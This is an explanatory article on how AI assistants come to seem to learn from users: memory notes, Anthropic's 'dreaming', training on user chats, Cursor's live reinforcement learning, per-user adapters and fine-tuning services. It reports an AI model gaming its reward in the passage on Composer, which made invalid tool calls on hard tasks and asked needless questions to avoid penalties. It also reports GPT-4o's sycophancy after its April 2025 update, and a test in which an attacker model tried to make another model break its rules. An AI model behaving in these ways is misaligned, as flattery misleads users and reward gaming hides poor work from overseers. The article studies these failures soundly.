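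At the launch, Anthropic also demonstrated dreaming on a simulation of drones landing on the moon. Nuñez (2026), in *Anthropic introduces "dreaming"*, reports that the agents first tried six landing sites, with mixed results. Overnight, a dream reviewed the attempts and wrote a guide to the descent. The next morning, the agents did better at the sites where they had done badly. The dream had already processed the failures at those sites, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the guide would help at a new one.

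Rewriting can also correct a note that is causing problems. Anthropic described such a case in November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026). While playing a video game, Claude had written down the wrong location for a building, and it went round in circles because it kept relying on the note. A dream compared the note with the original record of the session and corrected the error, and Claude then got through that part of the game. This repair was possible because the system had kept the full record. With only the notes, a dream could find a contradiction between two of them but might not be able to tell which was right.

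### What happens to the weights

Alex Albert, who leads research product management at Anthropic, told Nuñez that dreaming is "not doing updates to the weights or anything like that". The feature writes plain-text notes and guides, which later sessions can read.

OpenAI's announcement describes a background process that produces a text profile, and it doesn't mention weights. Users can read a summary of the profile and correct or delete what it contains. OpenAI also lets some users switch back to the older saved list. An edit to stored text can take effect the next time the software loads it, whereas removing one fact from a model's weights is much harder.

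The rules for business customers are stronger evidence. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on content from ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces. Administrators of Enterprise workspaces for regulated industries can still turn on the improved memory, so it must be able to work without training on those conversations. OpenAI could in principle train a small adapter for each ordinary user, but nothing it has described would require one, so the weights probably stay fixed.

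Training can still improve a memory feature. A company can train a model to keep and use notes well in general, perhaps with examples of invented users and tasks. This changes the weights before the product reaches the user, and the resulting model can then work with anyone's notes. Training a model on the notes of actual users is a separate practice.

| Process | What changes | Whose data causes it | Who receives the change | How soon |
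|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting stored notes | The memory store | The user's, or that of everyone whose sessions the job reads | Sessions that use the store | After the next rewrite |
| Training a model to use notes well | The weights of a new snapshot | Whoever supplied the practice tasks, possibly no real user | Everyone who uses the new version | On release |
| Training on users' memories | The weights of a new snapshot | Many users' | Everyone who uses the new version | On release |

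All three can happen in one product, but ChatGPT's background rewrite doesn't depend on the "Improve the model for everyone" setting.

Company statements can make the first two processes hard to separate. Albert told Nuñez that smarter models are "learning to write better notes for their future self". He seems to mean successive Claude models, each with its own weights, since he had just said that dreaming doesn't change the model. OpenAI says that in its test of recall, the model "is then rewarded" for using the relevant context correctly. That may mean only that a correct answer scores a point, but "reward" is also the standard term in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by adjusting its weights to make highly scored replies more likely. If OpenAI did train on such examples, the model would have become better at using memories before it saw those of any particular user.

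Differences between Claude models show how much this general skill matters. In tests that 杨 describes, Anthropic had several models play *Pokémon Red* while keeping notes. Over 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 created 413 files about battles, items and characters, many of which soon went out of date. It later spent much of its effort searching them, and won one of the game's badges. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and rules that it had checked. It won four badges, and Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game.

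Each model's ability to choose what to write came from its weights, while the facts about that game were in the files. But the badges are a rough measure of note-taking, because a newer model would probably play better even without notes. More specifically, Anthropic also found that memory helped models less when they were told to record only their failures than when they chose what to save.

Anthropic also tested whether models could turn wrong answers about a database into rules for later questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down unchecked guesses. Claude Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole process, and its files held tested rules, earlier answers and warnings about common traps. A user who switched from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 5 would see memory improve, partly because the weights are new, even if none of that user's notes were used in training.

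### The comparison with sleep

The name "dreaming" refers to the idea that the brain consolidates memories during sleep. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) makes the comparison and links to a 1995 paper by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly. In their theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly. It later reactivates them, including during sleep, and each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. After enough repetitions, the neocortex can support the memory without the hippocampus. The slow pace lets the brain fit new experiences in with older knowledge instead of overwriting it.

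In Anthropic's system, agents similarly record events quickly while they work, and a slower process later reviews many sessions and extracts what they have in common. OpenAI's background process also turns scattered remarks into a more general description of the user.

In the brain, the second stage changes the connections between neurons, and the nearest equivalent in a language model is its weights. Dreaming leaves the weights unchanged and produces another set of notes instead. To match the theory, the company would have to train the model on the old sessions. The model could then use what it learned without notes in its context. Currently, an agent that starts a session without the store has none of the knowledge that dreaming collected.

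An agent's notes also take up space in the model's context window every time it uses them. A dream can mark the most valuable notes for loading at the start of each session, but Anthropic found that loading too many makes the model worse at following instructions, according to 杨. Consolidation in the brain doesn't have this problem, since a person can remember the way to work without rereading notes each morning.

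Written notes have some advantages. A dream can check a memory against an exact transcript, which a sleeping brain doesn't have. A developer can read the result, restore an earlier version, or give the same memory store to many agents that took no part in the original sessions.

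## New model versions trained partly on users' conversations

A dream rewrites the notes about past sessions, but it doesn't train the model on them. Companies separately train new versions of a model on data that includes some of their customers' chats. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless users opt out. This training changes the weights, so the model does learn from its users, but it learns between releases, from many people's data at once, and everyone gets the same updated model.

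### From a chat to a new snapshot

A company first collects chats to train on. It can usually use a chat from a personal account if the user's settings allow it or if the user rates a reply.

Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that after collecting chats, the company unlinks them from the user's ID and uses automated tools to remove or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI also says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, judge the replies and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

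Filtering could easily remove what Katharyn wanted the assistant to learn. If a filter replaces her name with a placeholder, the example still shows that a user had to correct a spelling, but it no longer includes the right spelling.

Then the company trains the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this worked for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI took a base model that had already gone through the basic training on text and fine-tuned it on examples of ideal replies, which people or existing models had written. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored the model's replies. In the simplest version, the total reward for a reply y to a request x is

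R(x, y) = a₁r₁(x, y) + a₂r₂(x, y) + … + aₙrₙ(x, y)

where each r is one signal, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it, and each a sets how much that signal counts. OpenAI doesn't publish its formula, but it does say that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour.

OpenAI puts the resulting candidate through automated tests, safety checks and conversations with experienced staff. If it does well, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and usage with those for the existing model. Users' data can therefore help train a candidate, and their reactions help determine whether OpenAI releases it. GPT-4o had five major updates in the year after its launch in May 2024, about one every ten weeks. Some companies update their models much faster. The coding tool Cursor has run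 a cycle of about five hours.

A correction can be lost at any stage. The company might not select the chat, a filter might remove the important detail, other examples might outweigh it, or the candidate model might fail its tests. Katharyn could not know which had happened.

### The training switch and the memory switch

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT's training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that users can turn it off and keep their chat history. Anthropic asks Claude users to choose whether to allow training on their chats, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide. If they agree, Anthropic can keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting saves chats to the user's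 account and also controls whether Google can train on them. An earlier version was on by default for adults, according to a March 2025 notice from Google.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting | "Improve the model for everyone" | "Help improve our AI models" | "Keep Activity" |
| Effect of turning it off | OpenAI stops training on new conversations | Anthropic leaves new and stored chats out of future training runs | Google stops training on future chats |
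| If the user still rates a reply | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
| How to keep a single chat out of training | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

Opting out of training has further exceptions. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models it uses to enforce its rules. OpenAI may use content from its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, even when the user has turned training off. Opting out also has no effect on existing models. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that a user's earlier chats remain in any training run that has already started.

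The memory switch is different from all of these settings. OpenAI describes memory and model training as "separate settings". If Katharyn turns memory on and training off, ChatGPT can spell her name correctly tomorrow, but her chats won't contribute to the next model. If she does the reverse, ChatGPT may misspell her name tomorrow, even though the chat in which she corrected it could help train next year's model. If both are on, the saved note can also become training material, since OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* lists "chats and saved memories" among the content that "Improve the model for everyone" covers.

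Google's Gemini builds memories only when "Keep Activity" is on, so a user who wants memories has to leave on the setting that permits training. Turning "Keep Activity" off also disconnects some apps, including Google Workspace.

Model training and memory features also use chats for different purposes. Anthropic says it uses the chats in its training data only to make Claude better for everyone, not to build profiles of people. A memory feature is useful because it keeps a profile of one person.

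### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and newer data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

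An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the candid reply scores higher. If the ratings make up 40% of the total, the candid reply gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. Training would then make the model more likely to flatter everyone, including people who had never rated a reply.

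OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied partly on users' approval, which the new reward signal had already trained the model to win.

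By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt changed the context, c, for all users, and the rollback changed the weights, θ. Because a snapshot is deployed or withdrawn as a whole, the rollback also removed anything the update had improved.

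OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy. Still, ratings from some users helped to train a model that replaced the old one for all users within two days. OpenAI also found cases where a user's saved memories made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

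### Why an update can look like live learning

OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The model was still called GPT-4o, so to users the same assistant had started to behave differently. Someone who had spent weeks asking for more encouragement could reasonably have thought that ChatGPT had finally learned to give it.

ChatGPT has so many users that an update is bound to match many people's recent complaints by coincidence. If 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users had recently complained that its replies were too long, an update that shortened replies would look to about 12 million people like a response to their own complaints. They wouldn't see that people who had never complained were getting shorter replies too.

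Users can also think a model has changed when it hasn't. In 2023 many people believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that they were noticing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Willison also criticized OpenAI's lack of release notes, which left outsiders with little to check their impressions against.

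### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

People were already arguing over whether GPT-4 had got worse when a study found large differences between its versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
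| Writes code that runs and passes the tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code, after removing any text that isn't code | 52% | 70% |
| Answers opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answers questions that need several facts, using a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved on prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%. A single score can also mislead. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail when the researchers submitted it unedited. Once they removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one.

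The prompt for the prime-number test asked GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged about four, the length of "[No]". The June version called nearly every number composite (not prime), and because half of them were composite, it got about half right.

The first version of the study used only prime numbers. A commentary, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". It concluded that both were equally bad at the task, and argued that the study showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. A model has a capability if it can do something given a suitable prompt, and its behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. Most capabilities come from the long initial training,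 which companies rarely repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can bring them out or suppress them.

That conclusion was too strong. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March version still scored 84%, when guessing "prime" every time would have scored 50%. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The commentary left out composites with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random, and about 95% of the composites in their range have such a factor. The March version could apparently find many of these easy factors when it wrote out its steps. The June version skipped the steps, so its score doesn't show whether it could still have done so.

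For someone whose software has stopped working, the distinction may not matter much until they find a new prompt. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

Chen and colleagues compared two fixed snapshots, both of which OpenAI was offering to developers at the time, though the study is sometimes taken as evidence that ChatGPT changes as people use it. To check how much of the difference was due to chance, they ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey. Between runs, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. The versions did differ, but the study contains no evidence that users' data caused the differences.

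### Dated names and aliases

Developers specify a model by name each time their software sends a request. Some names always refer to the same snapshot. Others are aliases, which the company can point to a newer snapshot without the developer changing anything.

| Name | What it refers to | Can the weights behind it change? |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | One dated snapshot | No |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The newest dated snapshot of that version | Yes |
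| claude-sonnet-4-6 | One snapshot, although the name has no date | No |
| gemini-3.5-flash | A specific stable model | Not usually |
| gemini-flash-latest | The newest Flash release | Yes |
| chat-latest | The newest model in ChatGPT for paying users | Yes |

A model name without a date can therefore be either an alias or a fixed version. Anthropic says that developers often mistake claude-sonnet-4-6 for an alias. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it switches the model behind one of its "latest" names.

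OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to the chat-latest alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. The alias's reference page, *chat-latest*, describes snapshots as a way for developers to lock in a specific version, but it lists only chat-latest itself. A developer who liked the October model could not keep using it under this name after the November update.

People who use an app have even less control, because the company chooses the snapshot for them. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that the o3 model would leave ChatGPT that August, with no change for developers. ChatGPT users who relied on o3 would have to switch to a model with different weights, while developers' programs could keep using o3. A company can also change an app by editing its standing instructions or memory system, without changing the dated snapshot.

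### Changes under a fixed name

Even an unchanged model snapshot can behave differently from one week to the next. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its software encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had come out three days earlier. Both models got better at visual tasks but kept their names. A user who had been correcting Sol's descriptions of photos might have thought their corrections had caused the improvement.

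Researchers have found other shifts they couldn't explain. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) put the same moral dilemma to the same GPT-4o snapshot on March 5 and March 14. The model answered "Yes" 30.3% of the time on the first day and 14% on the second, though the rate was stable within each session. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers in June and August under one fixed model name. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in every run in August. The study concluded that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because developers can't hold constant the software that serves the model.

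An alias makes the cause even harder to identify. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas and compared the results with those from two months earlier. GPT-4o had hardly changed, but the balance of good and bad behaviour in ChatGPT-5 had reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI can move the name used in those tests to an updated version, so the two sets of results may come from different weights.

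The timing of a change can hint at its cause. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots to score the same items every day for several weeks. For most of them, scores for presidential actions given 25 days apart differed on average by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores given one day apart. For Mistral, the average difference rose from 0.67 to about 1.0 points, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month. A new version or new instructions would produce a sudden jump like this. In 2025, for example, Grok on X had three incidents in which a rogue employee or a faulty update altered its standing instructions, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

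Unannounced changes also occur where learning from users is an unlikely explanation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months, recording the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that hosts such a model usually has little reason to retrain it on customers' chats, but it may well change the serving software or compress the weights to save money. When the researchers asked two of the hosts about the suspected changes, both declined to give details, though one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

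## Products whose weights do change with use

The coding tool Cursor has retrained one of its models several times a day on users' reactions. If a programmer undid one of the model's edits in the morning, that reaction could help set the weights of the model they used that evening. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described this use of reinforcement learning (RL) in March 2026. The model does learn from its users, but they all get the same updated model.

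### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's model, Composer, edits code in the user's files and runs commands. Cursor serves a checkpoint, or snapshot of the model, to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor pick the model. Software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

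Companies usually train coding models in simulated environments, and Cursor does this too. A computer that runs the model's commands is fairly easy to simulate, but a person who reads the code and decides whether to keep it is much harder. The live loop avoids this problem by using real people.

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next change while the user types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

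0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. To raise its average reward, the model has to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong.

The training step uses a result called the policy gradient theorem. With J for the average reward, R for the reward that a reply y earns, and the same p_θ as before for the model's probabilities,

∇J(θ) = E[R(x, c, y) × ∇ log p_θ(y | x, c)]

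The term ∇ log p_θ(y | x, c) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. A positive reward moves the weights that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. E is the average over many replies, which must come from the current weights. After each update, the replies Cursor has already collected come from an outdated model, so it has to deploy the new one to users to collect fresh data. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, which was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

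The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these results from an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
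| Latency (the delay in responding) | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or say how many cycles they took. But a company that can repeat the process several times a day doesn't need large gains from each cycle.

All of Composer's users share the new weights, so one person's habits have as little effect as they do in an ordinary release. If Katharyn takes up programming and contributes 100,000 tokens to a batch of two billion, her share is 0.005%. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work.

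### Two loopholes in the reward

Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, which led Composer to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success at a hard task. A real attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

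In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many. Cursor saw in its monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward to stabilize its rate of editing.

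Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will object to a model that cheats, whereas a simulated test records a higher score. Their argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also used feedback from real people, many of whom had given flattery a thumbs-up.

### What live training can't do

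Cursor can't build a model from user feedback alone. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explained that people won't use a bad model, so they won't give it feedback. Cursor started Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on code and then on simulated tasks. Most of what Composer can do therefore comes from training that finished before users saw it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure to Cursor, described the later training on user feedback as an extra on top of this.

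Simulation also gives a clearer signal. A model can attempt the same simulated task 16 or 128 times, and the training software can compare the attempts, but a real request gets only one attempt. A strange result in the product interferes with someone's work instead of just wasting some computing time. Cassano added that the live loop is inefficient because chips sit idle while Cursor waits for new data. He also expected the cycle to get longer eventually, because agents are taking on longer tasks and users can't judge the work until it is done.

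It isn't clear whether Cursor still does live training. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Cursor had been working on model training with SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, since April, and Axios' *Scoop* reports that SpaceXAI trained its Grok 4.5 model alongside Cursor. In its own announcement, Cursor promised stronger and cheaper models but didn't mention live training.

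### An adapter for every user

A company could train a separate adapter on each user's habits without changing anyone else's model. In a model with 32 layers, a rank-8 adapter on four 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each layer would add about 8.4 million parameters per user.

| What is stored | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for one matrix | 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 65,536 weights |
| Adapter for the whole model | 65,536 × 4 × 32 | 8.4 million weights |
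| The same in bytes, at 16 bits per weight | 8.4 million × 2 | 16.8 MB |
| Adapters for 100 million users | 16.8 MB × 100 million | 1.7 petabytes |
| Text profiles for 100 million users | 4 KB × 100 million | 0.4 terabytes |

The adapters need about 1.7 petabytes of storage, roughly 4,000 times as much as the profiles. That would fit on about 85 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, before backups, so storage wouldn't stop a large AI company from keeping them.

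Running the adapters is harder, because users in a batch share one read of the main weights but each needs a separate adapter. A model of this shape has about 7 billion weights, or 14 GB. In a batch of 1,000 users, the adapters would add 16.8 GB, more than doubling the amount to read. If all 1,000 users shared one company's adapter, that adapter would add only 16.8 MB.

A text profile also takes up memory when the model uses it. Four kilobytes of English is roughly 1,000 tokens. The chips store intermediate results for each token and reread them whenever the model produces a new one. In this model, those results come to 2 × 4,096 × 32 numbers per token, or about half a megabyte. The whole profile would need about half a gigabyte, some 30 times as much as the adapter. Newer designs reduce this several-fold, and software can leave out notes that a request doesn't need, but memory alone still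 doesn't explain why companies prefer text.

Training is a better explanation. If each adapter needed one minute on one chip per day, 100 million users would keep about 69,000 chips busy around the clock. The company would also have to repeat much of this work whenever it replaced the underlying model, since an adapter is a set of corrections to particular weights and generally won't work with different ones. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, for example, developers can use a fine-tuned model only until OpenAI retires its base model. A text profile, by contrast, can be used with a new model on the day it comes out.

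### Forgetting

Training on new examples can also damage what a model already does well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989. It happens because the same weights contribute to many different abilities. Let L_old be the model's error on things it has already learned and L_new its error on the new examples. A small training step of size η that reduces L_new changes the old error by about

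ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

Each ∇ is the direction in which its error rises fastest. If the two directions roughly agree, the dot product is positive and both errors fall. If they conflict, the old error rises, and the training step doesn't prevent this because it uses only the new examples.

Developers can partly prevent forgetting by mixing older examples into the new training data, which is called rehearsal, or by training an adapter instead of all the weights. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 study led by Dan Biderman, found that training with LoRA, a type of adapter, reduces forgetting but also reduces how much the model learns. Developers can also remove an adapter to restore the original model.

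Cursor can run its regression tests on each new checkpoint because there is only one at a time. A company with 100 million adapters would have to test each one or accept that some users' assistants would get worse at untested tasks. A saved note can also make a model's answers worse, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

### Noisy feedback

People sometimes reject good code because they have changed their minds, or accept bad code because they are in a hurry. Jackson and colleagues call their objective noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress, but one person can't supply batches that large.

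Suppose 10% of replies get a dissatisfied follow-up, and a new version reduces this by 3.13%, as in Cursor's test, to about 9.69%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the company would need n replies from each version, where

n = 4 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.00313² ≈ 73,500

Cursor can collect that many quickly, but one person who sends 50 requests a day would need four years to try just one of the two versions. A personal model could learn faster from explicit corrections, such as how Katharyn spells her name, but those are also the easiest to save in a note.

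Long tasks add another kind of noise. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a session and get one score at the end, which doesn't show which call went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more targeted method, which Cursor added for that later model. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a hint at that point in the context, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the right call more probable. The software then adjusts the weights so that the model gives similar probabilities without the hint, which turns an improvement that came from the context c into a change in the weights θ. Cursor used this to prepare an ordinary release, but the same idea can work on a model already in use.

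### CLaaS: training an adapter on the job

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", presents a prototype that trains an adapter while an agent works. A developer connects an existing agent to it by changing one line of code. One chip runs the model and saves each conversation, with a score, in a buffer. A second chip repeatedly draws 32 saved examples at random, uses them to update a rank-32 adapter, and loads the new version into the running model. Conversations continue during each training step, which takes 5 to 10 seconds.

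The test used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with several complicated rules in its standing instructions. A second model tried to get it to break the rules, with up to three attempts per scenario, and learned from the outcome of each attempt. A program checked whether Qwen3-8B had followed the rules. Before training, it succeeded 54.3% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 27.2% when the attacker had three. The 100 scenarios came in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved a copy of the adapter after each group.

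They compared three training methods with a text-only version, which kept the weights fixed and put up to 20,000 tokens of feedback from earlier attempts into the context. Two of the training methods, PPO and REINFORCE++, are standard reinforcement learning methods that use the pass-or-fail score. The third, SDPO, also uses written feedback. A slowly changing copy of the model receives the feedback, and training moves the working model's probabilities towards the copy's, much as Cursor's training did with its hints.

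| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Points lost on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Feedback kept as text | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The best training method reached three times the final success rate of the text version and forgot half as much. The model did slightly worse with the text than with no memory.

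This is good evidence that changing the weights can teach a small model a general habit, such as resisting manipulation, that it doesn't pick up from a collection of examples. It is weaker evidence against the memory features that companies sell, because the text was a raw log that dropped its oldest entries when full. A dream would have tried to extract a few rules from it, and a larger model might have made better use of them. A program also scored every attempt, so the system never had to deal with ambiguous reactions from real people. The measure of forgetting covers only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so it wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic.

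Training was also easy to destabilize. Fallah and colleagues reused each saved conversation for several updates. With REINFORCE++, the final success rate rose from 31.2% when a conversation stayed in the buffer for one update to 43.9% when it stayed for 25. At 50, training collapsed because too many of the examples came from outdated versions of the model. SDPO could still use examples that old. Cursor limits the same problem by deploying new checkpoints quickly, but a personal assistant's user might not come back for days.

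### Services that train on a customer's data

Companies have been able to pay for a customized, or fine-tuned, model for years, but OpenAI, the largest supplier, is closing its self-service version. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, recalls that OpenAI's 2025 report for businesses compared fine-tuning to tailoring a store-bought suit. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. In July it cut off customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model for 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a training job. Tessl reports that OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, saying that its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning.

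Microsoft's Copilot Tuning service offered three options. "Tune context" set out an agent's goals and examples, "tune tool" connected it to other software, and "tune model" trained the weights on the organisation's documents. A company could therefore have a "tuned" agent with an unchanged model. Microsoft warns that if an employee whose data was used in training makes a valid request under privacy law to delete it, the organisation has to retrain the model. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, only customers with at least 5,000 Copilot licences qualified for the preview.

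Microsoft then paused the service. New tuning stopped by 20 August 2026, though agents with fine-tuned models kept running, according to a copy of the notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The replacement was due to enter preview in September with a "skill-based architecture". In many AI products, a skill is a folder of written instructions and scripts, so the new version may rely less on changing weights.

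Microsoft also has a service that uses reinforcement learning to train models on a customer's own data and processes. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a private preview in June and named Land O'Lakes, EY and McKinsey among the first customers. EY planned to give a tax agent built this way to 75,000 employees. Microsoft's own human resources department reported that successful task completion rose from 13% to 87%. The service produces new skills and control software as well as tuned models, and Microsoft doesn't say how much each contributed to the increase.

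Startups are relying more heavily on updating weights. Engram, which Dan Biderman founded with Jessy Lin, trains an adapter for each team on its documents and conversations, and works with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Biderman said that a model trained this way can use 100 times fewer tokens because it doesn't have to keep searching for and rereading the same files, and that it might make connections nobody would think to search for. These are the company's own claims. Biderman also said that it is hard to train on such data "without destroying the model", and that nobody yet knows which knowledge belongs in the weights and which in text. Engram needs direct access to the weights, so it mostly uses open models.

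Another startup, Trajectory, collects feedback from a customer's working product and uses it to retrain an open-weight model automatically. The business publication Inc. Russia reports that it has raised $45 million and that its customers include Harvey, Rogo and Nvidia. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the details of contract analysis and company valuation. Harvey also reported large gains from Anthropic's dreaming feature, so at least one company uses both saved notes and retraining. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* is a guide to building a loop similar to Cursor's with free software.

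| Service | What changes | Whose data causes it | Who receives the change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
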